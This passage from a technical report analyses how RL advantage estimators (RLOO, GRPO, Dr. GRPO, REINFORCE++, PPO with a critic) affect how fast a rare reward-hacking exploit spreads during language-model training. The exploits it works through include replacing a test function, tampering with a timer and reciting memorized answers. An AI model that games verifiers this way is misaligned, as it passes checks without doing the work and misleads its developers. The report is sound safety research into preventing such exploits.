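Removing the standard deviation shrinks the update least for an evenly split group, where it falls from 1/2 to 1/4. For a group with one success, the update shrinks by a factor of G/√(G − 1), which is 3.0 for groups of 8, 4.1 for 16 and 8.1 for 64. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar calculation and reports that the update shrinks by a factor of nearly 3 at a group size of 8 and up to 10 at sizes between 64 and 128.

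Suppose a developer drops the division and then doubles the learning rate, so that the model learns from evenly split groups as fast as before. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales its updates, makes some of this correction automatically. The push from a lone success is then weaker than under GRPO by a factor of

G / (2√(G − 1)),

which is 1.5 for groups of 8, 2.1 for 16 and 4.0 for 64. In the worked example, the time to reach 1/8 would be 567 units instead of 375. This remaining factor is the part that could let the model make more honest progress before onset. It is modest at the group sizes common in small experiments and more substantial at 64. Lone honest solutions lose the same factor.

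Bay and Yearick ran a simulation that shows both effects. It had 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single logit, with initial success rates taken from Llama-3.1-8B's results on Big-Math, a set of math problems. They trained for 150 steps with groups of 8. Among the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 without dividing by the standard deviation. A prompt on which only a rare exploit passes would belong to this quarter. The lower figure is better read as incomplete progress than as a stall, which is how Bay and Yearick describe it, because they also note that both objectives have the same endpoint.

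The runs differed only in whether they divided by σ. Omitting the division makes steps smaller on all prompts, which accounts for some of the gap. The difference is smaller when measured as a share of the total push, which doesn't depend on overall step size. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total push under GRPO and 14.3% without the division. As groups become very large, these shares would approach 24.7% and 13.9%.

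Some methods change the weights in the opposite direction. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a variant of GRPO that multiplies each prompt's advantages by its failure rate, so that training concentrates on hard problems. In a group of 8, a lone success keeps 7/8 of its GRPO push, while an evenly split group keeps half. The lone success then gets a larger push than the evenly split group, 0.29 against 0.25, whereas under ordinary GRPO its push is about two thirds of the evenly split group's. This variant would be a poor choice where the only successes on hard problems are exploits.

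There is little sign that dropping the division harms ordinary learning. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, while two runs with Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. These differences are about as large as the spread between random seeds, and all variants were still improving when the runs ended. The results suggest that the remaining slowdown of rare successes could come with little loss of average accuracy, although the experiment did not involve an exploit.

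### When the exploit pays more than one point

So far a success has been worth one point more than a failure. Suppose instead that the exploit earns D points more than every other rollout in its group. The advantage of a lone exploit becomes

- D under RLOO,
- D · (G − 1)/G under GRPO without std, and
- √(G − 1) under GRPO, as before.

Multiplying all reward differences by D also multiplies the standard deviation by D, so GRPO's advantage does not change. The expected push is pD under RLOO and still p√(G − 1) under GRPO. The exploit grows faster under RLOO than under GRPO once D exceeds √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of 8, 3.87 for groups of 16 and 7.94 for groups of 64. With D = 3 and groups of 8, the climb from 0.001 to 1/8 takes about 331 units under RLOO and 375 under GRPO.

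The LeetCode environment, with D = 3 and groups of 16, is close to this crossover. If every failed program compiles, a lone exploit has an advantage of 3.0 under RLOO, 2.8 under GRPO without std and 3.9 under GRPO. But RLOO gives larger advantages than GRPO when 2 to 14 of the 16 rollouts pass. With two passes, for instance, the advantage is 2.8 under RLOO and 2.6 under GRPO. Switching this environment from GRPO to RLOO at the same learning rate would thus weaken the push from a lone exploit by less than a quarter, far less than the fourfold reduction in the table of lone successes, and would strengthen the push from most other mixed groups.

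If every success on every prompt is worth the same D, changing D under RLOO amounts to changing the learning rate. The reversal matters more when exploits earn more than honest solutions. Suppose a task rewards fast programs, and an honest solution earns 1 point while a program that tampers with the timer earns 10. Under RLOO, a lone exploit has ten times the advantage of a lone honest solution. Under GRPO, both have an advantage of √(G − 1), the maximum for any rollout, whatever its reward. Standard-deviation scaling therefore limits the effect of an extreme reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found more exploitation under RLOO than under GRPO and offers this explanation.

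The same property makes GRPO sensitive to small differences in reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives the best response an advantage of 1.22 in both groups, whereas RLOO gives it 0.75 in the first and 0.075 in the second. In a diagnostic run with graded rewards like these, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. Under GRPO, an exploit that gains only a few hundredths of a point can therefore receive as large an advantage as one that gains far more, if the rollouts in its group otherwise score the same. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) traces the collapse of several training runs to this effect.

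The safer estimator therefore depends on the reward. If the verifier only passes or fails a response and a pass is worth one point, a lone exploit grows more slowly without division by the standard deviation. If an exploit can earn far more than an honest solution, the division slows its growth.

### Length normalization in Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss is normalised for response length, which can affect exploits. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours short responses among the successful ones. If an exploit takes 100 tokens and an honest solution takes 400, and both have the same advantage, each token of the exploit has four times the weight. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length, so all tokens with the same advantage have the same weight.

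An exploit that replaces the work of solving the problem will often be shorter than an honest solution, so GRPO's length normalization gives it extra weight. Dr. GRPO removes this normalization as well as the division by the standard deviation. An exploit may also be longer, for example if the model writes a serious attempt at the problem and then adds its own test function. Removing length normalization would then increase the exploit's weight relative to shorter honest solutions.

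Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. The reward rose similarly under both, but incorrect responses were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Length normalization can therefore change a model's behaviour even when it barely affects the reward curve, so a difference in exploit rates between GRPO and Dr. GRPO would not by itself show that the standard deviation was responsible. A cleaner test would treat length the same way in both runs. Li and colleagues' setup for the LeetCode environment would allow this, because it averages the loss over all tokens in the batch without separately dividing by each response's length.

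## REINFORCE++ and normalization over the whole batch

Unlike RLOO and GRPO, REINFORCE++ also compares a rollout with the rest of the batch, which may contain hundreds or thousands of responses to many prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable and less likely to overfit, and they interpret one of their experiments as a sign of reward hacking under GRPO. The main consequence for a rare exploit is that the size of the update depends on how well the model does on all the other prompts.

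### Two variants

In the basic variant, a training step turns rewards into advantages as follows:

1. The model samples one or more rollouts for each prompt.
2. The trainer subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model from the rewards.
3. It calculates the mean M_B and the standard deviation σ_B over the whole batch.
4. Each rollout gets the advantage A_i = (R_i − M_B)/σ_B.

The calculations below leave out the KL penalty. REINFORCE++ computes its baseline from the whole batch, so it needs only one rollout per prompt, and a batch of 1,024 rollouts can cover 1,024 different prompts. GRPO could not learn from such a batch, because each group would contain a single rollout whose reward equals the group mean, giving it an advantage of zero.

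The other variant, REINFORCE++-baseline, needs several rollouts per prompt. It first subtracts the group mean from each reward and then normalizes the results over the batch. The centred rewards in each group add up to zero, so their batch mean is already zero and only the division has an effect:

A_i = (R_i − M)/σ_C,

where σ_C is the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch. This is GRPO without std, with every advantage in the batch divided by the same number.

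The variants differ most on prompts where every rollout fails. If half the rollouts in the batch succeed, the basic variant gives each of these failures an advantage of −1, while REINFORCE++-baseline gives them zero. Hu and colleagues chose REINFORCE++-baseline for their tool-use experiments, where many prompts produced only failures, and found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training.

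### The case against dividing within a group

Hu and colleagues' first objection to GRPO is that its advantage estimates are biased. Suppose that each reward is a common value plus independent, normally distributed noise ε. An ideal advantage would be proportional to ε. GRPO divides by a standard deviation D that includes the rollout's own reward, so an unusually high reward increases its own divisor. They show that the average advantage of a rollout with noise ε is

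(1 − 1/G) · ε · E[1/D | ε].

The last factor varies with ε in any finite group, so the estimate is not proportional to ε. In a large batch, a single reward hardly affects the standard deviation, and the bias nearly disappears. But both factors that multiply ε are positive, so the bias changes only how strongly GRPO reinforces a better-than-average response. Removing the bias would therefore not remove the pressure toward an exploit.

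A second objection is that a small group can have a very small standard deviation, which makes GRPO oversensitive to tiny differences in graded rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, however, the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of 8 is 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges a centred reward at most about threefold. In a batch of 1,024 the smallest is 0.031, which allows enlargement of up to 32-fold, but only if all but one of the rollouts have the same result. That happens much less often in a batch than in a group of 8.

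The third objection is that GRPO overfits because it compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. Hu and colleagues support this mainly with experiments.

Using a single divisor also has theoretical support. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that normalizing a whole batch with the same constants leaves the optimum of its policy update unchanged, whereas factors that differ between prompts break its convergence guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that batch normalization changes the exact direction of the gradient. One reason is that the divisor differs between batches, so a batch with little variation counts for more in the long run. Neither point helps against an exploit, since the optimum that batch normalization preserves includes any exploit the verifier accepts.

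### The expected push in the basic variant

Take one prompt on which the exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Let b be the success rate in the whole batch, so that σ_B = √(b(1 − b)). In a large batch, the rollouts for this one prompt barely affect b. An exploit then has an advantage of (1 − b)/σ_B and a failure has −b/σ_B. Averaging as before gives the expected push:

p(1 − p) · [(1 − b) + b]/σ_B = p(1 − p)/σ_B.

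The batch mean cancels, as any baseline does, and dividing by the batch standard deviation σ_B leaves a multiplier of 1/σ_B. The last column below shows how long the exploit takes to grow from 0.001 to 1/8 if the batch success rate stays constant.

| Success rate in the batch | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier 1/σ_B | Time to 1/8 (units of 1/η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
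| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 496 |
| 5% | 4.4 | −0.23 | 4.6 | 216 |
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10 | 99 |

Under GRPO with groups of 8, the multiplier for a rare exploit is 2.65 and the climb takes about 375 units. The basic variant of REINFORCE++ is therefore slower than GRPO when about 17% to 83% of the batch succeeds, and faster outside that range. With groups of 16, GRPO's multiplier is 3.87, and the basic variant is slower when about 7% to 93% of the batch succeeds. The basic variant is never slower than RLOO at the same learning rate, because σ_B is at most one half, so its multiplier is at least 2.

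The multiplier also matters at success rates of 83% and above. It is the same at 99% as at 1%, so it rises again when the model has nearly mastered the training set. If only an exploit can pass the few prompts the model still fails, the exploit gets a tenfold multiplier once the success rate reaches 99%.

If one rollout in a batch of 1,024 succeeds, its advantage is √1,023, or about 32. The formula is the same as for a lone success under GRPO, with the batch in place of the group, so the advantage depends on how many rollouts the trainer normalizes over. Many PPO-style implementations normalize over smaller minibatches, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that these give noisier statistics. A lone success in a minibatch of 64 would have an advantage of about 8.

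The exploit considered so far works on only one prompt, but a flaw in a shared test harness may work on all of them. Suppose the exploit has probability 0.001 on every prompt and the model cannot yet solve any of them honestly. The batch is then effectively one group of 1,024 rollouts, with about one exploit on average. The expected push is about 0.025, compared with 0.0026 under GRPO with groups of 8. Growth from 0.001 to one half would take around 70 units of 1/η under REINFORCE++ and about 385 under GRPO. Ideal standard-deviation scaling gave 63, which was unrealistic for groups of 16 but is nearly right for a batch of this size.

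If the model honestly solves half of its attempts on the other prompts, an exploit with probability 0.001 gets an expected push of only 0.002, less than under GRPO. The basic variant thus gives a rare exploit its largest updates when almost nothing else earns a reward.

Subtracting the batch mean can also make an exploit's advantage negative. For example, if an exploit earns partial credit of 0.4 on a prompt where other responses earn 0, and the batch mean is 0.6, the exploit's advantage is −0.2/σ_B. Sampling the exploit therefore makes it less likely, even though it is the best response in its group. The other responses have an advantage of −0.6/σ_B, so the expected push on the exploit is still positive, at 0.4 · p(1 − p)/σ_B. But all of this push comes from making the zero-reward responses less likely, which slightly raises the probability of every alternative. A neural network may not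 follow the expected push closely over a few hundred steps, so the basic variant might delay partial-credit exploits more than the formula suggests.

### A lone success in REINFORCE++-baseline

For REINFORCE++-baseline, σ_C² is the average of the within-group variances. A group with k successes contributes k(G − k)/G², so a group with identical rewards contributes nothing. The table shows the advantage of a success that is the only one in its group, in a batch of 128 groups of 8. Some of the other groups are evenly split between successes and failures, and the rest have only failures.

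| Evenly split groups among the other 127 | Advantage of the lone success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 32 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 2.5 |
| 127 | 1.75 |

GRPO would give the lone success an advantage of 2.65 in every row, and GRPO without standard-deviation scaling would give it 0.875. Batch normalization still amplifies rare successes, but by an amount that depends on the rest of the batch. If fewer than about 44% of the groups are evenly split and the others are uniform, the lone success gets a larger advantage than under GRPO.

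Every rollout in the batch has the same divisor, so the dependence acts like a learning rate that changes from step to step. An honest solution found in the same step gets the same boost as the exploit, and an optimizer that rescales its updates cancels part of the change. REINFORCE++-baseline therefore weights groups within a batch as GRPO without std does. Once the learning rate is adjusted, it also slows learning from a lone success by the same modest amount.

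*TRiMS* (2026) cuts off long responses during training, which makes successes rare. It found that dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarged the advantages of the remaining successes too much, so it divides by the batch's standard deviation instead. GRPO gives every group with mixed results the same total squared advantage, G. Using the batch's standard deviation multiplies this total by the ratio of the group's variance to the batch's variance, so a group with one success counts for less than an evenly split one.

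The choice of rewards used to calculate the standard deviation can have a large effect on the advantages. *TRiMS* uses the original rewards, while REINFORCE++-baseline uses the rewards after subtracting the group means. Suppose that the model always solves 64 of the 128 prompts, always fails 63 and succeeds once on the last. The standard deviation of the original rewards is about 0.5, which gives the lone success an advantage of 1.75. Once the group means are subtracted, only the last group has any variation, so the standard deviation is much smaller and the advantage is 30. Two trainers that both "normalize over the batch" can therefore give the same success advantages that differ by a factor of 17.

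Many trainers also drop groups in which all rollouts have the same reward, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) do in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Dropping these groups before calculating σ_C removes the extreme values. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of 8, σ_C is at least 0.33, and the advantage of a lone success lies between 1.75 and 2.65, never above its value under GRPO. Averaging the loss over only the remaining groups gives each more weight, but this also happens in GRPO with the same filter. Setting a minimum standard deviation, which *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests for sparse rewards, would also prevent the extreme values.

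Normalizing over the whole batch gives less protection than GRPO against exploits that earn unusually high rewards. If every success in the batch earned 10 points instead of 1, the standard deviation would grow too and cancel the difference. But when only the exploit earns 10 points, its advantage is divided by the same standard deviation as an honest solution's, so it keeps its tenfold lead, as it does under RLOO.

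### The experiments of Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues base their most direct claim about reward hacking on training a chat model with a learned reward model. The KL divergence from the starting model rose quickly under GRPO, which they read as a sign of reward hacking, and more slowly under REINFORCE++. But the two final models scored almost the same on a chat benchmark, at 46.7 and 46.8.

This is weak evidence about exploits. A model can move a long way from its starting point by learning what its trainers intended, and GRPO's larger updates would increase the divergence faster even without an exploit. If GRPO had been exploiting flaws in the reward model, its quality on the benchmark would probably have dropped, but it didn't. The experiment also didn't separately check individual responses for exploits.

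A more informative experiment used only the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, for training and the 2025 AIME for testing.

| | Training questions (AIME 2024) | Test questions (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 |

The GRPO model's responses averaged 30 tokens, compared with 425 for REINFORCE++. Thirty tokens leave almost no room for a derivation, but a model can memorize an AIME answer because it is just a whole number from 0 to 999. Reciting a memorized answer earns the reward without solving the problem, so it counts as an exploit under this report's definition, although Hu and colleagues call it overfitting.

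On this reading, GRPO learned the exploit faster and further. But REINFORCE++ also scored 68.5 points higher on the training questions than on the test, which suggests that it had memorized most of the answers too. The difference between the two models on the test is tiny, because 2.5% of 30 questions is less than one question. The result is consistent with a slower exploit under REINFORCE++, but it gives no reason to think that the pressure to exploit had gone. It also doesn't show whether the slower growth allowed more honest learning, since neither model learned much that carried over to the new questions.

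In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, changing only the advantage estimator between runs. GRPO was slightly better on puzzles with two or three characters, and REINFORCE++ was better on those with four or more. On puzzles with eight characters, which were not in the training data, REINFORCE++ scored 36 and GRPO 20. On average, REINFORCE++ scored 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO's training reward rose faster at first, but REINFORCE++ levelled off at a higher reward and wrote longer responses, about 1,000 tokens compared with 600 for GRPO.

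This is better evidence that REINFORCE++ can help honest learning, because the improvement appears on harder puzzles the model had not seen. Hu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's short responses reflect memorization or superficial reasoning. They did not test this directly, and a model may write short responses because it has learned an efficient method.

The differences were smaller in ordinary mathematics training. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using 32 questions and eight answers per question in each step. With eight attempts per question, REINFORCE++ scored 21.0 and GRPO 19.0 on the AIME 2024 competition, and 60.5 and 59.2 on the AMC 2023 competition. With one attempt per question on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, GRPO scored 73.0 and REINFORCE++ 72.0.

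In the tool-use experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was trained to solve mathematics problems using Python. REINFORCE++-baseline averaged 24.1 over five competition tests, compared with 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from AIME 2025, where it scored 27.2 against 21.9. GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024.

None of these experiments includes a known loophole whose use the researchers could count. Hu and colleagues also say they could not establish how REINFORCE++ behaves beyond about 3,000 steps, so its advantage in the shorter runs might be a difference in speed that longer training would erase.

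### Other comparisons of normalization

Other researchers have mostly found that the choice of normalization matters little for ordinary learning. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, compares normalization over the group, normalization over a minibatch and no normalization, and reports no significant difference in evaluation scores or in the growth of response length. The developers chose the minibatch version because group normalization gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

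Khatri and colleagues made the same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The three methods performed similarly, and they chose batch normalization as "theoretically sound and marginally better." They then built a full training recipe and changed one component at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Switching back to group normalization changed the estimated final pass rate by no more than their error margin of 0.02.

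They fitted a curve to each run that separates the final pass rate from the speed of approaching it. They conclude that normalization mainly affects how efficiently the model learns and barely changes the pass rate it reaches. This suggests that switching to batch normalization would reduce honest performance only slightly, if at all. The runs used mathematics problems without a known loophole, so the result does not show whether batch normalization would delay an exploit.

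Khatri and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 at a constant batch size, and the fitted curves hardly changed. This agrees with the formula for REINFORCE++-baseline, in which a lone success has an advantage of (1 − 1/G)/σ_C. With σ_C fixed, going from 8 to 32 rollouts raises this advantage by only 11%, whereas under GRPO it would roughly double.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for batch normalization. Jian Hu, the first author of REINFORCE++, also co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent. The researchers trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. For the base models, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's standard deviation.

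But they also found a case where dividing by the batch's standard deviation did harm. On easy problems, the models soon gave nearly uniform results, so the standard deviation shrank and the updates became too large. Removing the division made training more stable and improved test accuracy. On hard problems, where the rewards stayed varied, removing it made little difference.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in PPO, where many implementations also normalize advantages over the batch. Once the model had nearly mastered its training problems, normalization kept enlarging the small advantages that remained. Without normalization, the model reached a comparable training reward and overfitted less, as measured on AIME 2025. Batch normalization is therefore a poor choice for a run that continues after the model has solved most of its problems honestly. The rewards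 that still vary then come from the few prompts it cannot solve, where an exploit may be the only response that passes.

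## PPO with a learned value baseline

RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ normally give every token in a response the same advantage. PPO can give each token its own, because its critic makes a new prediction of the reward after every token. If a program passes by replacing the test function, an accurate critic can trace the reward to the few tokens that begin the replacement. The effect on a rare exploit depends mainly on λ, a setting that controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions instead of the actual reward.

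### From one reward to token-level advantages

Here, s_t is the prompt plus all tokens before position t, and V(s_t) is the critic's prediction at s_t. With pass-or-fail rewards, the correct prediction is the probability that the current model will pass if it continues from s_t.

The trainer fits the critic by minimizing the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target. The simplest target is the response's final reward R, used at every token. Each response either passes or fails, so over many responses the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the probability of passing.

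PPO usually converts these predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It first calculates how much each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward received at that token, which is zero everywhere except at the end. The discount factor γ is usually 1 for language models. The advantage is then a sum over the current and all later tokens:

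A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, a token's advantage is just the change in the critic's prediction. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave A_t = R − V(s_t). *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) rearranges the sum in a way that makes the cases in between easier to read. If the reward arrives n tokens later and γ = 1,

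A_t = λⁿR + (1 − λ) · [V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(s_{t+n})] − V(s_t).

Everything before the final −V(s_t) is a weighted average of the actual reward and the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0.95, a common default, a reward 200 tokens later has a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. About 95% of the weight falls on the critic's predictions for the next 60 tokens. A reward that far away can therefore noticeably affect the token's advantage only if the critic has already learned to predict it.

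### A rare exploit with λ = 1

If only the exploit passes on a prompt, and it has probability p = 0.001, an accurate critic predicts 0.001 at the start of the response. The exploit's first tokens therefore have an advantage of 0.999. RLOO would give them an advantage of 1.

As exploits become more common, the critic is trained on more responses in which a particular opening, such as the line that defines `run_tests()`, is followed by a reward. Its prediction after that opening rises toward 1, so the advantage of the tokens that finish the exploit falls toward zero. The tokens up to and including the opening keep an advantage of 1 − p.

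This does not slow the exploit. The critic's prediction depends only on the text before each token, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. The finishing tokens also lose no useful training signal, because once the opening guarantees a pass, the choice of later tokens does not affect the reward.

The expected update toward the exploit also stays the same when the critic lags behind, for example by still predicting 0.1 when the exploit has reached 50%. PPO with λ = 1 and no further normalization therefore has the same growth law as RLOO.

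Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives an unbiased gradient however inaccurate the critic is, but makes updates noisier. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) qualify this in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, noting that the critic's errors don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, and that they can affect which tokens reach the clipping limit if the trainer makes several updates from one batch. A poor critic might therefore make it harder to predict the step at which an exploit starts growing quickly, but neither effect consistently works against exploits.

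### With λ below 1, growth depends on what the critic has learned

The table shows the advantages within one exploit whose opening token comes 200 tokens before the end, with p = 0.001.

| Setting and critic | 20 tokens before the opening | Opening token | 100 tokens before the end | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, critic predicts 0 throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 1, accurate critic | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
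| λ = 0.95, critic predicts 0 throughout | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1 |
| λ = 0.95, accurate critic | 0.36 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, PPO reinforces the end of the exploit but hardly touches the decision to begin it. To see what this does to growth, suppose that at one token the model either opens the exploit, with probability p, or writes something else that will fail. Let v be the critic's prediction after the exploit's opening and w its prediction after the alternative, and suppose that both stay constant until the response ends. The expected push toward the opening is

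p(1 − p) · [λⁿ + (1 − λⁿ)(v − w)].

At λ = 1 the bracket equals 1 and the critic drops out. At λ = 0.95 and n = 200, the critic determines nearly everything:

| Prediction after the exploit's opening (v) | Prediction after the alternative (w) | Push relative to λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the critic assigns the exploit's opening a lower value than an ordinary attempt, and the average update makes the exploit less likely. This error is plausible for an opening that was rare in the critic's training data. *TPPO* (2026) shows mathematical responses in which a PPO critic's predictions move in the opposite direction to the success rate measured by sampling.

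By the definition used here, a negative push removes the pressure toward the exploit, but only until the critic improves. The push is also very weak while the exploit is rare. At this strength, halving the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 would take about 10,000 units of 1/η, ten times as long as the exploit takes to become common under RLOO. Meanwhile, a run with 256 rollouts per step would produce about 25 exploits every 100 steps, and each would train the critic to predict a reward after the opening.

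The critic also often learns faster than the model it guides. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source project that trains reasoning models with PPO, the critic has five times the model's learning rate and gets 12 updates for each update to the model. If the trainer uses λ = 0.95 for the critic's targets as well as for the model, the reward barely affects the target 200 tokens earlier, and the critic has to learn the exploit's value backward from the end. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using λ = 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the model, so every token in the first exploit gets a target of 1.

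A low λ could still delay the onset of an exploit until the model has made more honest progress. A critic trained on thousands of ordinary solutions may predict high reward early in promising ones and so give them nearly full credit, while a new exploit gets less credit until the critic learns to predict its reward. This is the best argument that PPO gives some protection against rare exploits. However, the same delay would affect the first honest solution to a hard problem if it took an unfamiliar approach. The argument also doesn't apply to short exploits near the end of a response. A test function that does nothing may need only about ten tokens. If it comes last, the reward reaches its first tokens with a weight of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, even without any contribution from the critic.

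### When critic errors overpower the reward

Yuan and colleagues found a case in which the bias from λ = 0.95 changed what a model learned. Following common practice, they started the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. Such a network tends to give low scores to unfinished text, so the critic's predictions rose as a response got longer. GAE turned these rises into advantages that were too high for early tokens. The model's responses became much shorter, although the verifier probably didn't give short answers higher scores. PPO ended with a score of 5.6 on AIME problems, compared with 35.8 for GRPO.

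This kind of bias can favour an exploit as easily as hold one back. For example, a critic that pushes the model toward short responses could help a short exploit spread.

Training the critic on responses from the fixed starting model before reinforcement learning raised the score to 29.4. Also using λ = 1 for the critic's targets raised it to 41.9. Yuan and colleagues argue that the model's updates can use any value function without additional bias. Their derivation correctly drops the baseline V(s_t), but the critic's later predictions remain in the formula and depend on the token the model chose at position t. The result of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues therefore still applies, and an inaccurate critic biases the update when λ is below 1.

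The evidence on which λ works best is mixed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, compares PPO with GRPO on mathematics. PPO was considerably worse at λ = 0.95 and came close to GRPO at λ = 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also found that λ = 1 gave faster and steadier improvement, while response length collapsed at 0.95. But with a pretrained critic whose targets used λ = 1, Yuan and colleagues got scores of 41.3 at λ = 0.95 and 29.4 at λ = 1. A low λ seems to work when the critic is good, but with a bad critic it also slows honest learning, so even if it delays an exploit, the policy may make no extra honest progress in the meantime.

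*VAPO* (2025), a later system from ByteDance's Seed team, makes λ depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl),

where α is a constant. Longer responses get a higher λ, so the reward reaches further back. Even so, the reward's weight at the first token of a long response is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. With α = 0.1, that is about 0.00005. The decision to exploit still depends on the critic if the model makes it early in the response.

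### Normalization makes a good critic an amplifier

Many PPO implementations, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, also normalize advantages over the batch. As in REINFORCE++, this gives a rare success a larger advantage when the rest of the batch varies little. With a critic, the variation that matters is in the critic's prediction errors, not in the rewards.

A standard measure of a critic's quality is its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that it predicts. If this share is E and λ = 1, the standard deviation of the advantages is √(1 − E) times that of the rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured explained variances of 0.7 to 0.9 for its PPO critics on mathematics. Dividing the advantages by this smaller standard deviation would make a rare exploit's advantage 1.8 to 3.2 times as large as under the basic variant of REINFORCE++.

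If half the batch succeeds, the multiplier on the exploit's expected push is then between 3.7 and 6.3, compared with 2.65 under GRPO with groups of 8. The exploit would take roughly 160 to 270 units of 1/η to grow from 0.001 to 1/8, compared with about 380 under GRPO. This assumes that the critic's accuracy stays constant and the critic has not yet learned to predict the exploit. As with REINFORCE++, an optimizer that rescales its updates would undo part of the effect. Still, PPO matches RLOO's slower growth only if the trainer leaves out advantage normalization.

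### Does a critic devalue bad behaviour?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim in favour of critics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with both PPO and GRPO. The GRPO run collapsed around step 240. Its reward became unstable, and its responses filled with repeated text until they hit the length limit. The PPO run remained stable. They found that the critic gave lower values to repetitive text than to coherent text, and concluded that it identifies harmful patterns and discourages them.

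To test this, they took the tokens that followed the start of a repetition in the PPO run and compared their average advantage with what GRPO would have assigned. PPO's was lower in most training steps. But the critic's low values for these tokens cannot by themselves explain the difference. With λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(s_t), so a lower value raises the advantage whether the response passes or fails. In a failed response, a token in coherent text with a value of 0.5 has an advantage of −0.5, while a repetitive token with a value of 0.1 has an advantage of −0.1. If the response passes despite the repetition, the advantages are +0.5 and +0.9.

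Other differences between the algorithms may account for the result. The PPO runs normalized advantages across each batch. When all 64 rollouts for a prompt fail, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, whereas PPO can still give them negative advantages.

The finding has little bearing on exploits that pass the verifier. Repetitive text has a low value because it seldom leads to a correct answer. In a web post on the project, Hu, Han and colleagues call the example they display a "bad response". If an exploit always passed, the critic would learn to assign it a high value. In the LeetCode environment, an accurate critic would assign a finished exploit the same value as a legitimate solution.

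A critic that could recognize exploits would not necessarily help either. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a language model as the critic and has it write out its reasoning before estimating the value. This critic ranks possible next steps more reliably than the usual kind and handles unfamiliar inputs better. But if it is meant to predict the verifier's reward, recognizing an exploit should raise its estimate that the response will pass. Even a critic designed to undervalue exploits could change the expected policy gradient only when λ is below 1, and only because its predictions differed from the verifier's rewards.

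### How accurate critics are in long reasoning

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a PPO critic's predictions with success rates from 256 fresh continuations of each partial solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, at most about 65% of the predictions were within 0.05 of the measured rate. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic did little better than chance at giving the best step its highest value for most of training. The critic's errors grew toward the end of the response, where the text is more varied.

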